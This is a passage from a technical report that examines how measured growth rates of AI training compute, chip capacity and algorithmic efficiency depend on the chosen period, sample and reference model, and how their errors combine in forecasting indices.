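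Other fields differ less. Sevilla and colleagues found doubling times of 6.0 months for vision and 4.8 months for language between 2009 and 2022, or 4.0× and 5.7× a year (own arithmetic). For games they found 4.5 months, but the data were so scattered that the interval around this estimate included shrinkage.

The fitted rate also depends on how a frontier model is defined. Epoch AI's earlier rule selected models well above the average for those released around the same time, and would have given 3.7× a year on the 2024 data. The newer rule selects the ten largest models at any moment and gives 5.3×. The exact cutoff matters little, since every choice from the top 5 to the top 20 gives between 5.2× and 5.4×.

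Sevilla and colleagues advise against using only record-setting models to avoid the problem of definition, because a few outliers then determine the result. With the AlphaGo systems included, they found only seven records after 2016, and the interval for the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months. Removing two systems raised the number of records to nine, because it added models that had been too small to set a record when AlphaGo Zero was included.

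Missing data can also distort the sample. Because citations lag, Sevilla and colleagues had to judge for themselves which models from 2020 onwards were notable. Their data also came mainly from academic papers, and companies often don't publish the details of their largest models.

An extreme result of this kind appears in Clancy and Naugle (2026), *AI Sovereignty*, a study of AI as an instrument of national power. To estimate growth in training compute, they used the median notable model of each year from Epoch AI's database. The median grew 48× from 2023 to 2024 and 1.35× from 2024 to 2025. Their supplement also gives the mean and maximum for each year, and the growth factors we calculated from these are quite different.

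| Training compute of notable models (FLOP) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth 2023–24 | Growth 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 48× | 1.35× |
| Mean | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0× | 6.5× |
| Largest | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.76× | 13× |
| Models with a compute estimate | 65 | 48 | 37 | | |

In 2025, growth in the median almost stopped, the growth rate of the mean doubled, and the rate for the largest model went from a slight decline to 13×. The order of the three rates reversed from one year to the next. Over the two years together, the rates are 8.0× a year for the median, 4.4× for the mean and 3.2× for the largest model (own arithmetic).

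Clancy and Naugle attribute the 48× to the arrival of large language models. That is part of the cause, but small models also dropped out of the sample. The smallest model of 2023 used 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the smallest of 2024 used about 12,000 times more. When the smallest models leave a sample, the median rises even if nobody trains anything larger. Clancy and Naugle discard the 48× as exceptional and use 1.35× as their growth factor, though both numbers come from the same unstable sample. They also quote an estimate of 2.4× to 3.0× a year based on the cost of hardware. Over five years, 1.35× a year compounds to 4.5×, while 3.0× a year compounds to 243× (own arithmetic).

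### The current figure for training compute

Epoch AI currently estimates that the training compute of the five largest language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (interval 4× to 6×). In its data, that compute has risen by a factor of about 10,000 over the period. Because the period starts just after language models caught up with the frontier, it is a better guide to present growth than one starting in 2017 or 2010. But a forecaster has to know about that catch-up to see why 2020 is a good starting year.

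For notable models, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave a growth rate of 4.4× a year from 2010 to September 2025. The estimate had been 4.4× in 2022 and 4.1× in 2024, so it has changed little. But the weighting formula predicts a stable estimate for a long window, because new years are added at the end, where they count least.

Long-window rates are popular because they are precise and easy to quote. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, write that the training compute of frontier models doubled every 5–6 months over 2010–2024, which equals growth of 4.0× to 5.3× a year (own arithmetic). This average is accurate, but it doesn't show that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018.

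Even a rate fitted to the right period may not last. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers can't keep lengthening runs indefinitely, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date by the time it is finished. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about 2.9× (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer to plan and build, and that investors will want to see returns from one step before paying for the next. However, developers could make up for shorter runs by using more chips at once.

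### New chips and installed chips

The same questions arise for the hardware that limits how many instances can run. Its growth rate can also depend on whether we count the chips sold in each period or all the chips installed so far.

Epoch AI measures both in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by an Nvidia H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that total computing capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×), doubling every seven months. The wording suggests the installed stock, but Epoch AI got the rate by fitting a line to quarterly sales. The rates given earlier for quarterly sales, roughly 6× in 2023 and 2.5× a year since 2024, come from its October 2026 update, whose headline refers more accurately to "new" computing capacity.

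The 3.3× and the later figures are compatible because the 3.3× averages a boom and the slower period after it, so it doesn't match the growth rate of either. The January window ran from early 2022 to late 2025, which put the surge of 2023, when sales of Nvidia's H100 took off, close to the middle. That year made up about a quarter of the window but got more than a third of the weight in the fitted rate (own arithmetic).

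Part of it may also come from a change in coverage. Epoch AI's data start in 2022 for Nvidia and late that year for Google, but only in the first quarter of 2024 for AMD, Huawei and Amazon. These three account for about 232,000 of that quarter's 925,000 H100-equivalents, so adding them raises the quarterly total by a third. Epoch AI considers the effect on the growth rate minimal, because the three made up less than 10% of all chips counted up to then. But a line fitted to quarterly sales is affected by their share of that quarter's sales, which was 25%. If they had held the same share before 2024, correcting for the gap would lower the growth rate from 3.3× to about 2.9×. Their share was probably smaller in earlier years, which would make the correction smaller too. The surge doesn't depend on coverage, because Nvidia's sales alone grew 5.8× between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023 (own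 arithmetic).

Whether growth has slowed further since 2024 is unclear. Epoch AI finds some signs of it, but they aren't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a pause between chip generations, as Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Growth in a single quarter doesn't help settle the question. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, but nobody expects that pace to continue for a year, which would mean 16× growth (own arithmetic).

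The growth rate of the installed stock changes more slowly than that of sales. Suppose the stock is 1 at the start of 2022, and companies add 1 unit that year, 6 in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 37.5 in 2025. Annual additions grow 6×, then 2.5×, then 2.5×. The stock at the end of each year is 2, 8, 23 and 60.5, so it grows 4.0×, 2.9× and 2.6× (own arithmetic). If additions kept growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth would also settle at 2.5×. If additions stopped growing, the stock would still increase by the same amount each year. This example ignores chips that wear out, a loss Epoch AI considers negligible while sales grow so fast.

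MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth rate for the installed stock, 2.3× a year, comes from Epoch AI and covers only Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative total across all makers at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, but this counts chips sold, some of which were still waiting to be installed. The number of instances that can run depends on the installed stock, so a product index needs the stock's growth rate. Sales grew 6× during 2023, faster than the stock, and using that rate instead would have more than doubled MacAskill and Moorhouse's factor of 2.5× for inference compute.

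## How the measured rate of algorithmic efficiency depends on the reference model

Growth rates for both training compute and algorithmic efficiency depend on the period and the set of models measured. A rate for algorithmic efficiency also requires a reference model, because efficiency can only be measured by comparing two methods. Published efficiency rates range from no growth to about 60× a year, and the choice of comparison explains much of that spread.

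### Compute-equivalent gain

The *compute-equivalent gain* is the compute an older method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by what a newer method needs. If the older method takes 10²⁰ FLOP and the newer one takes 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4×.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) expresses the gain as a function *f*(*C*), where the newer method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) performs as well as the older method with compute *C*. Experiments on small models are enough to measure *f* if it is the same at every scale, but if *f* changes with *C*, a figure such as 4× is true at only one scale. Most forecasts assume that *f* is constant.

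Hernandez and Brown measured a 44× gain in algorithmic efficiency over AlexNet between 2012 and 2019. They set the target at 79.1%, the share of test images for which their trained AlexNet put the right label among its top five guesses. For each later classifier, they calculated the operations needed to reach that target by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it needed 44 times fewer operations in total.

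AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through its data but had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62, so nearly a third of the baseline's compute went to the last 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a gain of 30×. Over seven years, this would lower the annual rate only slightly, from 1.72× to 1.63× (own arithmetic), but over one or two years the effect would be large.

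Training details also affected the measured efficiency of the newer models. Many of them reached the target on exactly the 31st pass, when a standard schedule cut their learning rate tenfold. Smoothing that schedule often raised measured efficiency by 2× to 4× without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

Hernandez and Brown also compared systems on other tasks. The annual rates in the table are own arithmetic from their doubling times.

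| Older and newer system | Task | Gain | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, EfficientNet | Image recognition | 10× | 4 years | 17 months | 1.6× |
| AlexNet, EfficientNet | Image recognition | 44× | 6–7 years | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Seq2Seq, Transformer | Translation | 61× | 3 years | 6 months | 4× |
| GNMT, Transformer | Translation | 9× | 1 year | 4 months | 8× |
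| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | Go | 8× | 1 year | 4 months | 8× |
| OpenAI Five, its rerun | The video game Dota | 5× | 2 months | 25 days | 25,000× |

Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota figures cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of single research groups, so the last row does not establish an annual trend. The two translation rows both end at the Transformer, but their annual growth rates differ by a factor of two because one starts from a 2014 system and the other from a later one.

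Hernandez and Brown took the similar doubling times in the first two rows as evidence that the choice of accuracy target didn't matter much. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that it could matter a great deal. On a stricter measure that counts only a model's first guess, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 months for 84%, and 0.67 months (about 20 days) for 88%. The 60% rate is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.9× a year, and the 88% rate to about 250,000× (own arithmetic). Only the newest models could reach 88%, so that figure probably rests on a few models released close together.

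### A constant rate inside a scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to avoid depending on a single target. Their work is the source of the 3× a year in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They gathered 231 usable language models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's error in predicting the next word in standard collections of text. They then fitted a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts the error from the size of the model and the amount of training data. In simplified form it is

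*L* = *a*/*P*^*p* + *b*/*D*^*q*

where *L* is the error, *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To allow for progress, the fit treats each model as if it had more parameters and data than it really does, by factors of e^(*g*_*P* *t*) and e^(*g*_*D* *t*). Training compute is roughly proportional to *P* × *D*, so the log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is *g*_*P* + *g*_*D*.

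The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3× (own arithmetic). Combining the ten best versions of the formula gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The often-quoted total gain of 22,000× comes from extending the rate over 2014–2023. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and say they saw no gain as large as 10,000× anywhere in their data. Gundlach and colleagues, like many others, give the same total for 2012–2023. A 22,000× gain works out to 3.0× a year over nine years or 2.5× a year over eleven (own arithmetic).

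In this formula, a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor for small and large models. Ho and colleagues recognized that this might be wrong and tested versions in which the exponents *p* and *q* could change over time. These versions predicted new data about as well as the one they chose, so the data don't show whether better algorithms helped all models equally or helped large models more. The data also can't be used to separate gains from better algorithms from gains from better training text.

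Developers scaled up their models while improving their methods, so a statistical fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. Developers also know how good their algorithms are when they choose how much data and compute to use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on that choice. If developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit overestimates the effect of data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good algorithms let developers use less data, the fit overestimates algorithmic progress.

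Whitfill thinks the rate could be overestimated or underestimated, but points to a sign of overestimation. Controlled experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give an exponent on data of about 0.37, while the fit to historical models gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is divided by this exponent, so if the exponent is nine times too small, the log growth rate is nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, 3× a year would fall to about 1.13× (own arithmetic). Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues, for instance, attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

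Whitfill ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates but invented differences in algorithm quality. When the true rate was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% if quality and data size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% if the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much quality varies between developers, which nobody knows. Whitfill suggests addressing the problem by running experiments or by finding historical cases in which something changed a developer's compute but not the quality of its algorithms.

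### Rebuilding the old methods

Gundlach and colleagues, whose separate study of prices appears earlier in this report, ran experiments instead of fitting historical data. They built a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time, a procedure called ablation. They measured how much more compute the model needed with each older component to reach the same error.

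Most of the gains were modest. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each word's position in the text reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Rescaling the signal before each layer instead of after it gave a factor of 1.87. The training procedure AdamW gave a factor of 1.67 over its simpler predecessor. Changing the schedule for shrinking the learning steps made little difference.

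The combined efficiency gain from several algorithmic improvements was smaller than the product of their individual gains. If the gains multiplied, reverting four components to their 2017-era versions would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. The full set of changes, starting from an LSTM (the standard network for text before the Transformer), would have given a gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components suit one another, so an old part does more harm in a modern model than in its original setting. The size of the shortfall depends on the method. Using individual training runs instead of curves fitted across many runs changes the measured factors from 1.33× and 7.9× to 2.7× and 5.9×. Both methods put the combined gain below the product, so multiplying published improvements is likely to overstate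 algorithmic efficiency.

Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of only about 76× for small models, even with generous figures from the literature for better data, better tokenization, and other changes they didn't test. That is nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000× gain to be explained.

### The Transformer's growing advantage

The next experiments compared LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. Both kinds of model improve with more compute, but at different rates. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model can avoid, Gundlach and colleagues found that

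- the LSTM's remaining error falls in proportion to *C*^−0.067
- the Transformer's remaining error falls in proportion to *C*^−0.093.

The Transformer's curve is steeper, so its advantage over the LSTM grows as the target error falls. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a remaining error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The 7.9 figure is the same measurement as the combined gain in the ablations.

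The gain increases with compute because the two models have different scaling exponents. To match an LSTM that uses compute *C*, the Transformer needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.067/0.093), or *C*^0.72. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two, so it grows in proportion to *C*^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute makes the gain about 1.9 times larger (own arithmetic). The 2017-era Transformer's exponent, 0.089, is almost the same as the modern one's, which suggests that most later refinements give about the same gain at any scale.

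A second change also mattered more at larger scales. The Kaplan scaling guidelines of 2020 recommended spending most of any extra compute on bigger models. In 2022, a correction known as Chinchilla scaling showed that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the efficiency gain from this correction. The gain is 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18× at 10²⁴ (own calculations, except for the 3.7×). The formula assumes that developers followed Kaplan scaling and then switched to Chinchilla scaling, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

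The breakdown below extends both results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. The two smaller shares are this report's own calculations.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

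The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. A gain of 3,360× over 2012–2023 is about 2.1× a year. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, the total could be as low as 20×, or 1.3× a year (own arithmetic). Over a decade, someone training small models would have gained less from better algorithms than from better chips.

The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the fitted lines by a factor of about 60,000 (own arithmetic). Small errors in the exponents grow over that distance. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total would be between 485× and 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year (own arithmetic). That range assumes the measured errors at 10¹⁶ FLOP are right. Changing the exponents while holding the curves' other constants fixed instead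 gives a total anywhere from 17× to 2.16 million×.

The central figure has also changed between versions of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930× in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, about twice the latest figure. An LSTM with better-tuned settings could lower the figure further, since researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. The share due to scale-dependent changes has varied less than the total, and it stays above half when the exponents change.

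### Exponential against one model, flat against another

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, criticises the 8-month halving time with a hypothetical example. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then spend seven years training larger Transformers without inventing any new algorithms. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold with scale over that period, a researcher who uses the LSTM as the reference will find that algorithms improved tenfold, or about 1.4× a year (own arithmetic).

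Gundlach and colleagues consider a similar case with *mixture-of-experts* models, which are Transformers that use only part of their network for each word. They imagine a series of these models, all built with the same methods, with training compute growing 4.1× a year. The compute-equivalent gain rises 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary Transformer, so its growth rate is zero.

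Both measurements are correct. The first is how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match each year's model, and that multiple keeps growing. The second replaces the LSTM with a method that scales as well as the new one, and the multiple stays constant. The second is more useful to a developer forecasting the results of next year's research, because developers would not train an LSTM instead.

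The flat line depends on the gain from mixture-of-experts models staying at 2×, which may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites one study that puts the gain at 7× for 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20× for 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it increases with compute. If it does, progress measured against an ordinary Transformer wouldn't be flat either, and a researcher would have to use a mixture-of-experts model as the reference to get a rate of zero. This would strengthen the case that most gains depend on scale.

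Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study that found that filtering out poor training data helps at small compute budgets but stops helping at large ones. Forethought suspects that gains from the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models grow with scale, but nobody has measured them at different scales.

### What this does to a product

An index that multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency treats them as separate sources of growth, but efficiency may rise partly because compute does. In the mixture-of-experts example, compute growth of 4.1× a year brings efficiency growth of 1.63× a year, so efficiency is proportional to *C*^0.35, where *C* is training compute. Effective compute, the product of the two, is then proportional to *C*^1.35 (own arithmetic).

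Effective compute grows 4.1 × 1.63 = 6.7× a year with the LSTM as the reference, and 4.1× with an ordinary Transformer (own arithmetic). Both products describe those years without double counting, but problems arise when a forecaster changes one factor and leaves the other alone. Suppose growth in compute slows to 2× a year. Keeping 1.63× for efficiency gives 3.3×, but if efficiency growth depends on compute growth, efficiency grows only 1.27× and the product 2.5×. On the same assumption, if compute stops growing, so does efficiency (own arithmetic). A forecaster who predicts rapid progress on a fixed stock of hardware therefore can't simply use an efficiency rate from a period when compute was growing 4× or 5× a year.

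*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explicitly assumes that the factors are separate. Its calibration assumes that equal gains in algorithmic efficiency and training compute have the same effect on capability, and it ignores differences by scale, as stated in a footnote.

Scale-dependence doesn't necessarily mean future progress will be slow. Forethought argues that it lowers estimates of how fast algorithms improved at constant compute in the past, but also makes the past a poorer guide to the future. Some improvements that are useless at today's scale, and so undetectable, might become useful with more compute. A developer who scaled up a long way and then held compute constant could find many of them at once. There is no direct evidence for this, though the Transformer's value was much less obvious in small experiments.

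*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a more ordinary kind of double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. They may well record this as a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but anyone who estimates compute from the number of chips and a constant 60% utilization has already counted that gain as compute.

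The same post checks its argument against a real case. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat, a recent small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, costs $73. The post attributes this 600-fold fall, as a guess, to 6× cheaper hardware, 8× better data, 5× better learning algorithms and 2.5× better use of the hardware. Without the cheaper hardware, the fall is 100×, or 1.9× a year over seven years. Learning algorithms alone account for 1.3× a year (own arithmetic). The author reports no experience of training language models, but even a guessed split shows how much the rate depends on what "algorithmic" includes.

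*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also uses GPT-2 as a reference, and estimates that the compute needed to match its prediction error fell 700× from 2019 to 2026, or 2.5× a year (own arithmetic). The two estimates use the same reference model and period, but they differ because one measures dollars and test scores while the other measures operations and prediction error.

### Newer and higher estimates

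Estimates that cover recent models and their test scores tend to be higher than 3× a year, partly because they include improvements made after the main training, which Ho and colleagues left out in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists two estimates for the whole development process, 3.5× from 2025 and 10× from 2026.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To separate algorithms from compute, they assumed that

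capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is what extra compute is worth and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*).

The estimates of *k* come from comparing models within families that share the same data and methods and differ mainly in size. This partly answers Whitfill's objection, because better algorithms can't explain why the larger models in a family do better. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168 and *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

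The answer varies a lot with the family that supplies *k*.

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Growth per year, most capable models (95% interval) | Growth per year, models with the best algorithms (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |

When *k* is low, compute explains little of the rise in scores, so the formula assigns the rest to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Across the families, the rate for the most capable models ranges from 1× to 50×.

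The two growth columns track different models. The most capable model at a given time may lead because of a very large training run, while another model trained with less compute may have better algorithms. Tracking the models with the highest *b* gives a central estimate of 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

These figures don't show whether efficiency gains depend on scale, because the formula uses the same *k* for every generation of algorithms. A change like the one from LSTMs to Transformers, which raised the value of extra compute, would appear as a rise in *b*. Ho, Denain and colleagues say they didn't have enough data to test this.

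### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest rates come from measuring how quickly developers reduce the training compute needed to match a score that a model has already reached. Some forecasters have done this for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on a composite of ten benchmarks, they fitted a line to the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model.

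The median score level gives a rate of 16× a year, and a weighted average of the levels gives 57×, which people usually round to 60×. Individual levels range from about 2× to 30,000× a year. Those who favour this approach give a lower overall estimate, nearer 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Critics reply that the method is unreliable because it can return 2× or 30,000× depending on the chosen score. They also suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 had inflated the result, since both used huge amounts of compute for their ability and so were easy to match with less. Leaving out both models lowers the weighted average from 57× to 44× and doesn't change the median, so they can't be the main cause. But the drop shows that the average is sensitive to a few models.

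Other objections are harder to test. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, or test questions may have leaked into the training data, and either would make catching up look faster. Reasoning models can match an older model with less training compute because they use more inference compute, which the comparison doesn't include. On the other hand, the figures leave out many of the most efficient models because their developers don't disclose how much compute they used.

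The two sides ended up fairly close. A defender of the high estimates expected the compute needed to match a score that one model reached in September 2025 to fall 20-fold in a year, and a critic expected it to fall about 13-fold. The critic said this kind of comparison exaggerates the underlying progress, but agreed that 3× was too low for catching up.

Catching up should be faster than moving ahead. Developers who follow know that the goal is possible, and sometimes roughly how to reach it. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, an option the first developer to get there doesn't have. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute of the final training run, and distillation also draws on the compute used to train the larger model. Supporters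 of the catch-up measure include distilled models, arguing that anyone trying to match an existing model will use whatever help is available.

Progress at the frontier is harder to measure, because nobody scales up old methods to match the newest models. Hernandez and Brown instead used the rate at which the compute needed to match AlexNet fell. This is reasonable if the two rates are similar, but the recent estimates suggest they may not be.

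An index for the largest training runs should use the frontier rate, because its compute factor describes the leading developers, who have no stronger model to distil. Applying a rate of 16× or 60× a year to their compute would credit them with efficiency gains that only followers get.

A count of AI systems at a fixed ability corresponds more closely to catching up, but it depends on savings in running a model, not in training one. Two Alibaba models show how far these savings can differ. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a training efficiency gain of about 40× a year (own arithmetic). But it cost about as much per token and used many more tokens per answer, so each answer cost more.

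## How far the combined rate moves when the choices change

Log growth rates add when factors multiply, so their errors add too. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) measures how large an error is likely to be. For an index with three factors, the variance of the combined log growth rate is

Var[*g*(*I*)] = Var[*g*(*N*)] + Var[*g*(*C*)] + Var[*g*(*A*)] + 2 Cov[*g*(*N*), *g*(*C*)] + 2 Cov[*g*(*N*), *g*(*A*)] + 2 Cov[*g*(*C*), *g*(*A*)]

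The covariance (Cov) of two errors is positive if they tend to go in the same direction, negative if they tend to offset each other, and zero if they are unrelated.

### If the errors are unrelated

Sources report intervals with different coverage, which need converting to standard deviations before they can be combined. If errors are normally distributed on a log scale, an 80% interval spans 2.56 standard deviations, a 90% interval 3.29 and a 95% interval 3.92. The standard deviations below are this report's own calculations, based on that assumption.

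- Training compute grows 5× a year, and Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4× to 6× gives a standard deviation of 0.12.
- For algorithmic efficiency, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article by Anson Ho from February 2026, gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The standard deviation is 1.26. This figure includes gains from better data and post-training.
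- For inference compute, a reasonable central value is 2.5× a year, the recent growth in new chip capacity, because the installed stock tends towards the same rate. If it is as uncertain as Epoch AI's January estimate for chips (2.7× to 4.1×), the standard deviation is 0.13.

The combined rate is 125× a year. If all covariances are zero, its 80% interval runs from 25× to 635×, and algorithmic efficiency accounts for 98% of the variance. Better chip counts would therefore add almost no precision. Even knowing both compute rates exactly would narrow the interval only to 25× to 625× (own arithmetic). Ho adds that his best guess might change from one day to the next.

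Unrelated errors partly cancel, so multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends exaggerates the uncertainty. Training compute provides a test because it is the product of chip speed, number of chips and training time. Epoch AI estimated annual growth, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, at 1.36× to 1.48× for chip speed, 1.5× to 1.91× for number of chips and 1.37× to 1.71× for training time. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives 2.8× to 4.8×, a ratio of 1.73 between high and low. Under the rule for unrelated errors, the ratio would be 1.40 (own arithmetic). Epoch AI also multiplied the three quantities for each model and fitted one line to the products. The range for that line's growth rate was 3.58× to 4.93×, a ratio of 1.38, so independence is a good approximation for these three factors.

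### When one factor absorbs the other's error

Independence is a poor approximation for algorithmic efficiency, because researchers often estimate it as the progress that compute doesn't explain. In the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues, capability is *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*. Let *s* be the yearly rise in capability. Compute accounts for *k* × *g*(*C*) of it, and dividing the rest by *k* gives the growth of efficiency:

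*g*(*A*) = *s*/*k* − *g*(*C*)

Adding *g*(*C*) to both sides gives

*g*(*C*) + *g*(*A*) = *s*/*k*

The combined rate does not depend on the assumed growth in training compute. The capability of frontier models rose 0.55 units a year, and the average *k* was 0.168, so effective compute grew about 26× a year. Efficiency must have grown 6.6× a year if training compute grew 4×, or 4.4× if it grew 6×, and the product is 26× in both cases (own arithmetic). Overestimating one factor leads to an exactly offsetting underestimate of the other, so a forecaster who treats the two errors as independent will report too wide an interval for the combined rate.

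The errors cancel only if both rates come from the same data, not if a forecaster takes efficiency from one study and compute from another. Errors in *k* don't cancel at all, since *k* divides the whole sum. The three model families in the study give values of *k* from 0.12 to 0.20, which put the combined rate from 98× down to 16× a year (own arithmetic).

The bias that Whitfill describes in studies of language models works the same way. Rearranging Whitfill's formula shows that if a fit underestimates the usefulness of extra data by half, the estimated combined log growth rate of data and efficiency is twice the true rate. The whole excess is attributed to efficiency, because the growth in data is taken directly from the records.

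Other links between factors make errors add up. Training and inference draw on the same supply of chips, so a forecaster who is too optimistic about chips will be too optimistic about both. Critics of MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that if algorithms stopped improving quickly, companies would probably invest less in compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model a link in the other direction. They assume that the only input to algorithmic progress is compute for experiments, *E*. In the long run, this gives

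*g*(*A*) = (*λ*/*β*) × *g*(*E*)

where *λ* measures how much extra experiments speed up progress and *β* how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute for training and experiments grows at the same rate, halving that rate on a log scale also halves the growth of efficiency.

If efficiency growth is tied to compute growth, a forecaster can't slow compute and leave efficiency unchanged, as with the scale-dependent methods described earlier. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3.5× (their own estimate), halving the log growth rate of compute alone gives a combined rate of 7.8× a year. With the link, efficiency's log growth rate halves too, and the combined rate is 4.2×. After ten years the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 525. The link also makes the standard deviation of a forecast 40% larger than if efficiency were equally uncertain but independent of compute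 (own arithmetic).

Their assumption is strong because it rules out rapid software progress on fixed hardware. The link also weakens if researchers' labour matters, unless hiring slows along with compute. But MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar assumption in their moderate scenario, where every tenfold increase in training compute brings a 5.4-fold gain in efficiency. Treating the factors as independent can therefore overstate uncertainty about past growth and understate it for future growth.

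### Rates from different windows

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes its growth rate for training compute from 2010 to 2024, its rate for algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023, and its rate for installed chips from the years since 2019. Because these periods differ, the product of the three rates isn't the growth of the index over any actual period. The mismatch matters because the rates for compute and chips changed a lot over time.

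Multiplying growth rates from different periods can give a misleading combined rate. Frontier training compute grew 6.9× a year from 2010 to June 2020, and sales of chip capacity grew about 6× in 2023. Both figures are accurate, but their product is an extreme 41× a year because it combines two booms that happened years apart. The rates that Epoch AI gives for recent years, 5× and 2.5×, multiply to 12.5× (own arithmetic).

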